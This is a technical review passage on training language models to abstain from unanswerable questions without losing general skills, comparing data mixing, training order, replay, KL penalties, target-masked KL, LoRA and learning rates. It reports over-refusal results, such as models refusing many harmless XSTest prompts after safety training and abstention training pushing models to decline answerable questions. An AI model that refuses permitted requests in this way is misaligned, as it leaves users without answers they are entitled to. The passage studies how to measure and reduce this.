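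Each cell in the next table gives the starting model's score, the score after training on event data only, and the score with TULU-3 added, in that order. PopQA tests factual knowledge, MMLU-Pro contains difficult exam questions, and IFEval and IFBench test instruction following. The last row gives the share of 258 unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
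|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 33.0 / 26.8 / 31.1 | 19.7 / 19.1 / 19.2 | 19.9 / 17.6 / 18.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.5 / 40.4 / 43.8 | 40.9 / 35.5 / 37.4 | 38.9 / 34.1 / 36.5 |
| IFEval | 74.2 / 77.2 / 79.1 | 82.6 / 76.9 / 81.7 | 78.6 / 77.2 / 78.6 |
| IFBench | 22.8 / 14.0 / 24.8 | 30.3 / 24.5 / 27.9 | 22.1 / 11.6 / 20.4 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 81.0 / 69.0 / 83.3 | 77.1 / 62.8 / 65.9 | 66.7 / 72.5 / 74.8 |

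Mixing in TULU-3 data improved all 15 scores. Across the four general tests, it reduced the average loss relative to the starting models from 4.4 percentage points to 0.7. The effect was larger when Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 1,536 facts. Llama's IFEval score fell from 74.2% to 38.6% after training on event data alone, but only to 72.1% with TULU-3 mixed in. The difference between the two training results is about 180 of the test's 541 prompts, far too many to be due to chance within the test, though a single bad training run could have exaggerated it.

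Olmo and Gemma did not fully recover on MMLU-Pro, remaining 3.6 and 2.4 points below their starting scores. The largest falls were in mathematics, computer science and chemistry, which the event data barely covers. History scores also fell, by about 4%. When the researchers added preference pairs about real historical facts, Llama's accuracy on history questions rose by 3.7%. General data may therefore need to cover the skills at risk.

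These results are only indirect evidence about abstention training. The number of abstention pairs is the same with and without TULU-3, but the models also learned hundreds of invented facts, which could have caused much of the damage. Llama and Olmo abstained less after event training than before, despite thousands of abstention examples. Zheng and colleagues also don't report the effect of TULU-3 on a starting model without event training. With TULU-3, Llama finished above its starting score on IFEval, so some of the improvement may be new learning rather than preserved ability.

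### When the model sees the ordinary data

The full method trains on all the event pairs and then on TULU-3, so it doesn't minimise the mixed loss at each step. In the 150-fact experiment, Zheng and colleagues compared this order with several others, including versions with HelpSteer2, another general preference dataset. The starting model declined 82.9% of the unanswerable questions and scored 44.5% on MMLU-Pro.

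| Order of training | New-event questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| TULU-3, then event pairs | 81.0% | 70.0% | 43.5% |
| Event pairs, then TULU-3 | 85.6% | 70.0% | 45.3% |
| Event pairs, then HelpSteer2 | 85.0% | 42.9% | 43.0% |
| Alternating TULU-3 at every step | 89.5% | 2.9% | 46.1% |
| Alternating TULU-3 every 100 steps | 77.9% | 82.9% | 44.4% |

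Alternating at every step gave the best scores on both new events and MMLU-Pro, so a trainer who checked only for lost capabilities would have picked this model, even though it had almost stopped abstaining.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that alternating between datasets at every step dilutes the abstention data. But the same datasets produced far more abstention when training alternated between them every 100 steps, so the overall share of abstention pairs can't be the whole explanation. Checkpoint selection may also have contributed, because the researchers chose checkpoints by accuracy on event questions or MMLU-Pro, and neither test rewards abstention. The 100-step result may also depend on which dataset came last.

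The abstention scores are also imprecise. They appear to rest on 70 questions, and the paper reports both 70.0% and 82.9% for what seems to be the same method, event pairs followed by TULU-3.

### Knowledge refusals before safety refusals

Order also matters when a model learns to refuse for two different reasons. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compares SFT on knowledge refusals, using CRaFT, with SFT on safety refusals, using FalseReject. FalseReject teaches the model to refuse unsafe requests while still answering harmless ones that look similar.

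The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on each dataset alone, on one dataset and then the other in both orders, and on a shuffled mixture of the two. Each cell gives the MMLU score, then the GSM8K score.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 / 65.5 | 69.0 / 62.6 | 71.2 / 47.6 |
| Knowledge refusals only | 65.5 / 42.3 | 70.8 / 37.5 | 65.2 / 45.2 |
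| Safety refusals only | 57.4 / 50.3 | 67.5 / 71.1 | 56.7 / 50.9 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8 / 66.6 | 70.5 / 70.1 | 69.6 / 51.8 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6 / 35.3 | 61.5 / 60.2 | 60.3 / 45.3 |
| Both, shuffled together | 55.4 / 52.3 | 64.3 / 61.6 | 62.5 / 46.3 |

Training on knowledge refusals alone lowered GSM8K scores by 23 points for Llama and 25 for Qwen, while MMLU scores rose slightly for both. Testing only factual or multiple-choice questions would have missed this large loss of mathematical ability. The loss is consistent with the concern that training on short answers discourages a model from reasoning before it answers.

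However, some of the GSM8K changes may reflect solution length. The paper describes a limit of 256 new tokens for all text generation, which could cut off a correct solution before its final answer. Qwen's starting score of 62.6% is suspiciously low, since Song and colleagues measured 90% for the same model after reinforcement learning on solvable problems.

When safety training came second, MMLU stayed within 1.6 points of the starting score in all three models, and GSM8K rose. When safety training came first, Llama lost 16 points on MMLU and 30 on GSM8K. It also refused 74.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test of excessive safety refusals, compared with 15.2% when safety training came second. Its correct answers on TriviaQA fell from 63.1% to 42.2%, but only to 57.5% when safety training came second.

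The better order also left Llama less cautious than the reverse order did. Llama answered 12.0% of TriviaQA questions incorrectly, compared with 8.3% in the reverse order and 19.8% before training. The tradeoff was better for Gemma, whose wrong answers fell from 19.6% to 8.8% while its correct answers fell by less than a percentage point.

The paper's explanation is that safety training broadly suppresses responses, and measurements of the models' internal states make this plausible. The average change in a model's state between an answerable prompt and a refused one was similar for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where the two changes matched best. Training on one kind could therefore strengthen the other.

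Another possibility is that FalseReject works partly like ordinary instruction data. Its answers to harmless requests include structured reasoning, so training on it last could restore skills that short answers had weakened. This doesn't explain everything, because safety training alone lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 15 points. The researchers also used these same benchmarks to choose the better training order, which may slightly inflate its results.

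In all three models, training on the two datasets shuffled together gave worse results on both tests than training on knowledge first and then safety. Llama also declined 47.9% of TriviaQA questions after the shuffled run, compared with 30.5% after the knowledge-then-safety run. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, fine-grained mixing made the model abstain too little. Shuffling therefore may not preserve the balance between answering and refusing that separate stages produce.

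### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of ordinary instruction data on abstention training. Zheng and colleagues come closest, because they keep the abstention pairs fixed, but their models learn new facts at the same time. Wei and colleagues include no refusals in their training data, and the study of refusal order includes no general instruction dataset. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting individual training examples, but doesn't test how much ordinary data to include. It calls the effect of training data on abstention during realistic SFT "underexplored".

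A direct test could start with 8,000 trivia questions, half with refusals as targets. One model would train on these questions once, and another would train on them twice. A third would train on them once, mixed with 8,000 ordinary instructions, so that it trained on as many examples as the second. A fourth would train on the instructions alone, to measure how much they improve the starting model. If the third model kept more of its coding and writing ability than the first two while abstaining correctly just as often, and the fourth showed no similar gain, the instructions would be the likely reason.

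## Replaying earlier data and penalising drift from the starting model

Ordinary instruction data can come from any source, so it may differ a lot from the data that gave the starting model its skills. Replay uses that earlier data, or data like it. A KL penalty discourages drift from the starting model without requiring any of that data.

### Replay without the original training data

Few trainers have the original training data they would need for exact replay. Wei and colleagues had it for the Flan-PaLM models. The developers of Jupiter-N had some of it for their starting model, Nemotron 3 Super, because its post-training data is public. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), they replayed some of Nemotron's original instruction-following conversations and added examples that the unmodified model had generated.

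Developers of most downloadable models publish the weights but not the training data. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) therefore use *approximate replay*, which substitutes similar public data. They train the model to predict each next token, as in pre-training, on random passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. These passages contain no chat conversations, so they resemble only the model's pre-training data.

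Replay doesn't have to slow learning of the new task. In Kotha and Liang's *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), replaying general web text reduced forgetting, measured as loss on such text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that Kotha and Liang's method also made the new data up to 2.06 times as efficient when they introduced that data late in pre-training.

### The penalised objective

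Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, and $\ell_\theta(x,y)$ the SFT loss on prompt $x$ with target $y$. Riemer and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell_\theta(x,y) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big], \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of both terms is the nat. At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary SFT.

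KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of the two models matters. The formula above uses *reverse* KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which is large when the trained model gives high probability to outputs that were unlikely under the starting model. *Forward* KL, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, is large when the trained model gives very low probability to outputs that were likely under the starting model.

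Some methods also use KL as the main learning objective, where it measures distance from a training target instead of from the starting model. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to match a teacher's probabilities. On facts from recent news, the model reached 38% accuracy with forward KL but only 11% with reverse KL. Reverse KL weights each output by the model's probability of producing it, so outputs the model almost never produces have little influence. In a simulation in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), forward KL caused slightly less forgetting when the distribution being trained had a single peak, while reverse KL caused less when it had several. These results don't show which direction works better as a penalty.

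The penalty requires the starting model's probabilities for every training example, which takes an extra forward pass. Riemer and colleagues estimate that this increases the computation for full fine-tuning by a factor of 1.5, assuming that forward and backward passes take equal computation. With full fine-tuning, the penalty also requires a second copy of the model in memory. LoRA avoids this because the trainer can recover the starting model by switching off the adapter. Riemer and colleagues expect LoRA to keep the extra computation small too, but the adapter changes the output of the first layer it touches, so later layers still have to process both versions. *Mask the Target* (Xu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that a similar penalty made each training step take 18% longer and use 10% more memory for a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA.

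Replay costs more. One replay example for every new example doubles the training computation if both have the same length.

### An experiment that varies both

Riemer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 instruction models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They used LoRA adapters no larger than 0.46% of the model, and trained separately on five tasks:

- rewriting text in simpler words
- replying with empathy in a conversation
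- writing a question that a passage answers
- explaining why two sentences are unrelated
- writing headlines

Each task had 1,000 training and 1,000 test examples. The researchers scored responses with BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations to compare a response with a reference. Before training, the models' average BERTScore was about 81. To measure forgetting, the researchers averaged scores on six general benchmarks: HellaSwag, HumanEval, IFEval, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. They ran every combination of task and settings with seven random seeds.

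The table below averages the results over all four model sizes. A negative fall means that the general score rose.

| Replay examples per new example | β | Fall in general score | Gain on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
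| 7 | 0.001 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

Without replay or a penalty, larger models lost more general capability, with drops ranging from 9.3 points for the smallest model to 20.9 for the largest. The 14B model's general score fell from 68.3 to 47.4, slightly below the 1.5B model's score of 48.1 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples of headlines or simplified text was enough to cause these losses, even with LoRA.

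Equal replay alone removed about two thirds of the forgetting and left the task gain almost unchanged. A penalty with β = 0.01 removed over nine tenths of the forgetting, but the task gain fell from 2.5 to 1.8. Equal replay with β = 0.001 kept the whole task gain and reduced forgetting to 2.8 points. Adding more replay helped little. The paper's claim of a sevenfold reduction in forgetting applies to runs with at least three replay examples per new example, which take four times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

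Combining the penalty with replay may change how it works. Riemer and colleagues describe replay as enlarging the training dataset, so their penalty presumably applies to the web text as well as the new tasks. If so, it limits drift on much more varied text.

None of the five tasks involved abstention. Each required the model to do something it could already do fairly well, in a slightly different style. Abstention training teaches the model to replace a confident guess with a refusal, which is a bigger change and conflicts more with the penalty.

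### When the penalty did not help

Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Continual Learning*, got much worse results with reverse KL. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on long reasoning traces about finance and science, then tested it on five general benchmarks, where the starting model averaged 78.0.

| Training data | KL coefficient | Accuracy on the new task | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
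| Finance | 0 | 73.4% | 23.6 |
| Finance | 0.001 | 73.4% | 23.2 |
| Finance | 0.01 | 71.3% | 21.3 |
| Finance | 0.1 | 66.0% | 10.6 |
| Science | 0.001 | 81.7% | 62.5 |
| Science | 0.01 | 79.7% | 60.1 |
| Science | 0.1 | 75.9% | 64.3 |

On finance, the strongest penalty lowered both scores. The HumanEval score fell to exactly 0, which suggests unstable training or a broken output format, since a model that was gradually forgetting would probably still solve some problems.

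Chavan and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't prevent forgetting, but their science results are less clear because this comparison doesn't include a science run without the penalty. In a separate evaluation with a higher starting average, ordinary SFT on science lowered the general score by 25.5 points. The penalised runs lost between 13.7 and 17.9 points, so the penalty may have helped.

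The two studies differ in response length and in which weights they train. Their coefficients may not be comparable either. If one program averages both the SFT loss and the penalty over a 50-token response, while another averages the loss but sums the penalty, the same β is 50 times as strong in the second. A trainer who copies β = 0.01 from a paper also needs to compute the penalty the same way.

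Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023) had earlier questioned whether LoRA needs a penalty at all. In *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, they trained LLaMA 7B with reinforcement learning and compared its responses with those of an older OpenAI model. Judge models preferred LLaMA's responses 46.7% of the time when training included a standard KL penalty, and 48.2% when it didn't. But this measured instruction following, the skill the training was meant to improve. Riemer and colleagues' results show that a LoRA model can gain on its new task while losing many general skills.

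### Replaying the model's own text

A model can also generate its own replay data. Riemer and colleagues tried this but found it hard to get examples diverse enough to make a meaningful difference.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had more success. They gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a text and let it continue. The model produced text like its pre-training data, including the start of a clinical trial report, a discussion of Cinderella and some Python code. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and measured forgetting by its average accuracy on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge.

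Adding a forward KL penalty on the self-generated text almost eliminated forgetting. The penalty worked equally well on public text from the OLMo 3 project. But training the model to predict the next token of the OLMo text, as in Riemer and colleagues' approximate replay, caused more forgetting than using no replay.

The mathematics of replay suggests why. If the starting model generates a text $z$, the forward KL is

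$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_0}\big[\log \pi_0(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_0}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the second is the ordinary next-token loss on $z$. Replaying the model's own text is therefore equivalent, on average, to penalising forward KL on that text. With text from another source, next-token training pulls the model towards a new distribution, while a KL penalty still discourages changes to its original predictions. The penalty is also less noisy, because it compares probabilities for every possible next token and not just the one in the text.

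This doesn't explain why next-token replay worked for Riemer and colleagues. OpenWebText may be closer to Qwen's training data than the OLMo text is to Llama's, or replay may have prevented so much damage that the mismatch hardly mattered. Marek and colleagues tested only one model above a billion parameters, a small one, and used three multiple-choice benchmarks. Text generated without a request may do less to protect conversation or creative writing.

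Marek and colleagues also found a limit to replay in smaller experiments. A model with 6 million parameters that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn Spanish without getting worse at English, even with a penalty on replayed text, while a similar model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could. They argue that the heavily trained model had no spare capacity. Abstention training involves far less new information than learning a language, so this limit may matter less.

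### Why the penalty pulls towards guessing

Because the starting model usually guesses at unknown questions, a penalty for departing from its behaviour is partly a penalty for abstaining.

Suppose the model can respond to the DuBridge question in only two ways, by guessing or by saying "I don't know", and the starting model abstains 1% of the time. If training raises this to 90%, the SFT loss falls by $\log(0.90/0.01) \approx 4.5$ nats. The reverse KL rises from zero to

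$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.01} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.99} \approx 3.8 \text{ nats}.$$

At β = 0.01, this adds about 0.04 to the loss, far less than the 4.5 nats saved. The next table shows the same calculation for other abstention rates and for forward KL.

| Abstention after training | Fall in SFT loss | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 99.9% | 4.6 | 4.6 | 6.8 |

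Forward KL keeps growing as the guess disappears, while reverse KL can never exceed 4.6 here. With forward KL, the abstention rate that minimises the penalised loss is

$$p = \frac{1 + 0.01\beta}{1+\beta}.$$

The best abstention rate is 99% at β = 0.01, 91% at β = 0.1 and about 50% at β = 1. With reverse KL, it stays above 99% at β = 0.1 but falls to about 28% at β = 1. The penalty therefore still allows frequent abstention when β is small, as in *Abstain-R1*, which uses a coefficient of 0.001 in its reinforcement learning stage.

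Real training is less favourable than this example. Riemer and colleagues' models lost more than two thirds of their task gain at β = 0.1, a value that has little effect in the example. They trained on few examples, and if they summed the penalty over tokens, it may have been stronger than β implies.

The example also assumes that every target for the question is a refusal. In practice, the model may be unable to tell unknown questions from similar known ones. If a share $r$ of the targets for a group of such questions are refusals, forward KL changes the best abstention rate from $r$ to $(r + 0.01\beta)/(1+\beta)$. At β = 0.1, a model that always picks its likelier response would refuse these questions only if $r$ were above about 55%, instead of 50%. The penalty therefore reduces abstention first on questions with mixed targets, which prevents some over-refusal but also allows some wrong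 answers. A trainer should recheck correct abstention whenever β changes.

The size of the change from the starting model may itself cause forgetting. *MixSD* (2026) hypothesises that targets with low probability under that model disrupt its earlier behaviour most. An unfamiliar refusal sentence would be such a target. If the hypothesis is right, a trainer could reduce the damage by using a refusal the starting model already produces when its prompt permits abstention. *RL's Razor* (2025) similarly reports that KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicts forgetting.

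### Applying the penalty only where the model should stay the same

The trainer can avoid much of this conflict by leaving unknown questions out of the penalty. Let $D_{\text{abs}}$ be the abstention training set, and let $D_{\text{keep}}$ contain questions the model can answer and general prompts, such as requests for code or stories. The objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_{\text{abs}}}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_{\text{keep}}}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

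On the Lion Air question, which the model can answer, the penalty now directly discourages over-refusal. If abstention rose there from 1% to 90%, the penalty would be 2.2 nats, and nothing in the SFT loss would offset it. The forward direction suits this purpose because the penalty grows without limit as the probability of the correct answer approaches zero. The trainer can also use a larger β, since the penalty no longer directly opposes the refusals that the model is supposed to learn.

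Researchers have used this kind of selective penalty outside abstention. Marek and colleagues apply theirs only to replayed text. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) uses a similar penalty when teaching BERT, an early language model, the invented word "blorked". At each update, the penalty compares the model with its original version on 100 random sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of books, while the new sentences affect only the prediction loss.

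For abstention, the method depends on accurate labels. If a question that the model answered by luck ends up in $D_{\text{keep}}$, the penalty preserves a guess. General prompts can also lead the penalty to preserve invention, since the starting model may make up details when asked for an essay on an obscure battle. Known and unknown questions also look alike, so protecting answers to known questions will still encourage the model to answer some unknown ones. A trainer could leave borderline questions out of the penalty and check a sample of the starting model's responses to the general prompts for invented facts.

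None of these studies tests a selective penalty in abstention SFT. The Binary RAR paper varies a KL penalty, but in reinforcement learning.

### Leaving the target token out of the penalty

Another way to reduce the conflict is to keep every training example in the penalty but ignore the token that training is trying to promote. Xu and colleagues call this *target-masked KL* (TMKL). At each position, they remove the target token $y$ from both models' probabilities and rescale the rest to sum to one:

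$$\pi^{\setminus y}(c) = \frac{\pi(c)}{1-\pi(y)}, \qquad c \neq y.$$

They then add the forward KL between the two rescaled distributions to the SFT loss, with a weight $\lambda$ that they set to 1.

Ordinary forward KL splits into a part that depends only on the target's probability and a part that depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. If $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the target's probabilities before and after training, then

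$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = p_0\log\frac{p_0}{p_\theta} + (1-p_0)\log\frac{1-p_0}{1-p_\theta} + (1-p_0)\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0^{\setminus y}\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\setminus y}\big).$$

When training raises $p_\theta$ above $p_0$, the first two terms together pull $p_\theta$ back down. TMKL drops those two terms and keeps the final divergence without its weight of $1-p_0$.

In the two-outcome example, TMKL leaves only the guess, so the penalty is zero at any abstention rate. With more possible outputs, TMKL preserves the starting model's ranking of the alternatives. A model that learned to refuse the DuBridge question would still give the same guess if it had to answer, so its answers on a forced-answer test should be much the same as before.

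Masking the target token in the penalty works best if every refusal starts with the same token. Suppose half the refusals start with "I" and half with "Sorry", and the starting model gives each of these tokens 0.5% probability and the guess 99%. After training, each refusal token has 45% and the guess has 10%. When the target starts with "I", "Sorry" remains in the penalty. Its share of the remaining probability has risen from 0.5% to 82%, which adds about 1.7 nats to the penalty. Varying the refusals can make abstention less mechanical, but it would bring back much of the conflict between the penalty and the abstention training. A trainer could avoid this by masking every token that can begin a refusal.

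### Results with TMKL

Xu and colleagues report most of their results as perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity means the model predicts a text better. They measured forgetting on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, a set of narrative passages. The table shows their results with LoRA, averaged over three seeds.

| Model and training text | Method | Perplexity on new text | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity |
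|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, mathematics | Starting model | 3.21 | baseline | baseline |
| | SFT | 3.05 | +37% | +42% |
| | SFT with full KL | 2.86 | +10% | +12% |
| | SFT with TMKL | 2.87 | +4% | +2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical papers | Starting model | 7.18 | baseline | baseline |
| | SFT | 6.43 | +18% | +33% |
| | SFT with TMKL | 6.55 | −2% | −0.5% |

TMKL prevented nearly all the increase on general text. It also improved learning of the new text on the smaller model, but on the larger one it reduced the improvement on that text by about a sixth.

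The evidence that an output penalty reduces forgetting is stronger than the evidence that masking the target does. In the table, TMKL prevents 89% of the WikiText increase and 95% of the LAMBADA increase, compared with 73% and 71% for full KL. But elsewhere in the paper, full KL with the same weight is only 1 to 4 percentage points worse. Xu and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to tuning the full KL penalty's weight, but tuning should have made full KL better, not worse.

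TMKL also has less effect when the adapter changes the model aggressively. With PiSSA, an adapter that starts from the main directions of the original weights, SFT raised WikiText perplexity by 136%, and it still rose by 47% with TMKL.

Xu and colleagues advise against using TMKL unchanged when training is meant to change the model's preferences among other tokens, as in removing bias or making a model safer. Abstention training partly fits this description. It mainly aims to make refusals more likely, which TMKL allows, but a developer might also want the model to stop favouring a particular false answer.

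### What perplexity misses

Perplexity averages over every token, so it can miss over-refusal, which can depend on a single token. Suppose a 1,000-token test text contains one question and answer, and abstention training lowers the probability of the answer's first token from 90% to 1%. The total loss rises by about 4.5 nats, or 0.0045 per token, so perplexity rises by less than 0.5%. A model could refuse every factual question and still appear unchanged on this test. WikiText would be even less sensitive, because encyclopedia articles rarely contain questions addressed to the reader.

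Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote. It doesn't show how the model's own mistakes affect the rest of a story or program it is writing, where each mistake becomes part of the context for what follows. Xu and colleagues' coding check has this weakness because it measures how well the model predicts a reference solution to each HumanEval problem, not whether the model's own program runs. Their TriviaQA check is more relevant to over-refusal because it measures the probability of the correct answer, which would fall sharply if the model were about to refuse.

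Their tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct use responses that the model wrote itself. After LoRA training on medical papers, its IFEval score fell from 45.2 by 5.2 points without TMKL and 0.4 with it. Its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a judge model marks out of ten, fell by 0.85 without TMKL and 0.08 with it. Its refusal rate on 100 XSTest prompts fell by 15.5 percentage points without TMKL and 0.5 with it, and Xu and colleagues count the larger fall as a loss of safety. The medical papers didn't teach the model to refuse or to stop refusing, so the penalty preserved its existing behaviour.

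## Updating fewer weights, or moving them less

A trainer can also protect the starting model's skills by training only a few of its weights or by changing the weights in smaller steps.

### The LoRA update

For a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA's correction gives the new matrix

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}AB.$$

$A$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $B$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Most programs start with $B$ at zero, so the model doesn't change until training begins.

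The trainer adjusts $r(d+k)$ numbers for each $d \times k$ matrix at rank $r$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at rank 16, that is 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the matrix's 16,777,216 entries. At rank 256, the share is 12.5%.

Training few numbers doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. At rank 1, the adapter has only 8,192 numbers, but their product changes every entry of the matrix unless some of them are zero, and the formula doesn't limit how large those changes can be.

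For an input $x$, the adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}A(Bx)$ to the matrix's output, so $B$ measures $r$ features of the input and $A$ maps each measurement to a change in the output. If $B$ measures how much the input resembles a short factual question, and $A$ pushes the model towards the first token of a refusal, a rank-1 adapter could make the model decline both the Lion Air and DuBridge questions. Low rank limits how many independent changes an adapter can make to a matrix, but it may not prevent over-refusal, because one change could be enough to cause it.

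*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) studies a simplified mathematical model of attention. The analysis suggests that forgetting sets in sharply once LoRA's correction to the weights passes a certain size, and that there is a similar threshold in the number of layers.

### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) argued in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that LoRA protects general capabilities. They trained Llama-2-7B on code or mathematics, tuning the learning rate separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. To measure forgetting, they averaged accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

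Models trained on coding instructions averaged 50.9% on general benchmarks with rank-64 LoRA and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. Rank 64 forgot less partly because it learned less, reaching only 41.7% on HumanEval after four passes through the data. But rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on HumanEval (49.8% against 49.7%) and still forgot less.

The results for mathematics were less favourable to LoRA. After 16 passes through the instruction data, the average score on three general tests was 56.7% with rank-256 LoRA and 55.9% with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning had reached 64.1% on GSM8K after two passes, while LoRA reached its best score, 63.4%, after eight. Because forgetting tends to grow with training time, Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off on this dataset. The general tests were all multiple-choice, so they could not detect damage to writing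 or instruction following.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) also found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning when both fitted the new task equally well, but that LoRA forgot more at large learning rates. The LoRA models that forgot more had many "intruder dimensions", which are strong directions in the weights that differ from those in the original matrix.

Later experiments, including those by Riemer and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, found substantial forgetting with LoRA. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also reports substantial forgetting with plain LoRA. Its method estimates which weight changes would most damage performance on data similar to the model's earlier training data, then penalises those changes more heavily. This reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points, and estimates from a broader range of data worked better.

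None of these studies compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on abstention data at the same level of correct abstention. The results for code and mathematics differ too much to predict the outcome. A direct comparison would need several learning rates and ranks to find models that match on correct abstention.

### Smaller learning rates

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, argue that many reports of severe forgetting come from learning rates that are too high. They fine-tune three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on MedCalc, which has about 10,000 training examples that each give a short patient note and ask for a medical calculation, such as a risk score. They measure general performance as the average score on IFEval, GSM8K and HumanEval.

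The researchers also tested LoRA and four other ways to reduce forgetting:

- *L2 regularisation* adds a penalty proportional to $\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$, the squared distance between the current weights and the starting weights.
- *Model averaging* mixes the starting and fine-tuned weights after training.
- FLOW gives more weight to examples that the starting model already handles well.
- Token-adaptive loss reweighting (TALR) gives less weight to target tokens that the model considers unlikely.

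Each cell in the table gives the MedCalc score, then the general score, averaged over the three models.

| Method | Learning rate 0.000001 | Learning rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4% / 69.2% | 55.8% / 38.1% |
| L2 regularisation | 50.6% / 69.7% | 55.5% / 39.5% |
| LoRA | 18.1% / 49.0% | 26.6% / 48.3% |
| Model averaging | 19.8% / 72.7% | 40.1% / 64.4% |
| FLOW | 46.9% / 69.2% | 55.3% / 45.0% |
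| TALR | 50.1% / 71.7% | 54.2% / 50.2% |

With ordinary SFT, dividing the learning rate by five raised the general score by 31 points and lowered the MedCalc score by only 2.4 points. None of the special methods balanced the two scores as well at the higher rate. TALR at the higher rate scored 0.8 points higher on MedCalc than ordinary SFT at the lower rate, but 19 points lower on the general tests.

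These figures are a poor guide to how well LoRA works. One of the three models, Gemma3-4B, scored exactly 12.41% on the general tests at both learning rates, although its MedCalc scores were very different. This suggests a problem with its output format or with the evaluation. Without Gemma, LoRA's general averages were 67.4% and 66.2%. LoRA's low MedCalc scores also suggest undertraining. If LoRA was trained at the same learning rates as the other methods, those rates were probably too low, since successful LoRA runs elsewhere used rates at least ten times higher.

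Lin and colleagues explain the effect of the learning rate with an upper bound on forgetting. Let $\Delta$ be the improvement on the new task, $\lambda$ the size of each update to the model's output probabilities, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ constants that depend on the model and data. Under their assumptions,

$$\text{increase in loss on general text} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda.$$

Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged, so the bound doesn't guarantee that forgetting will disappear. Actual forgetting may also be well below the bound.

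In a related result, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of unlikely tokens in a target. Consistent with this, training on product labels without reasoning tolerated a higher learning rate than training with reasoning. A fixed refusal may also tolerate a higher learning rate, because the tokens after "I don't" are easy to predict. But the theory concerns average loss on general text, which is a poor guide to over-refusal.

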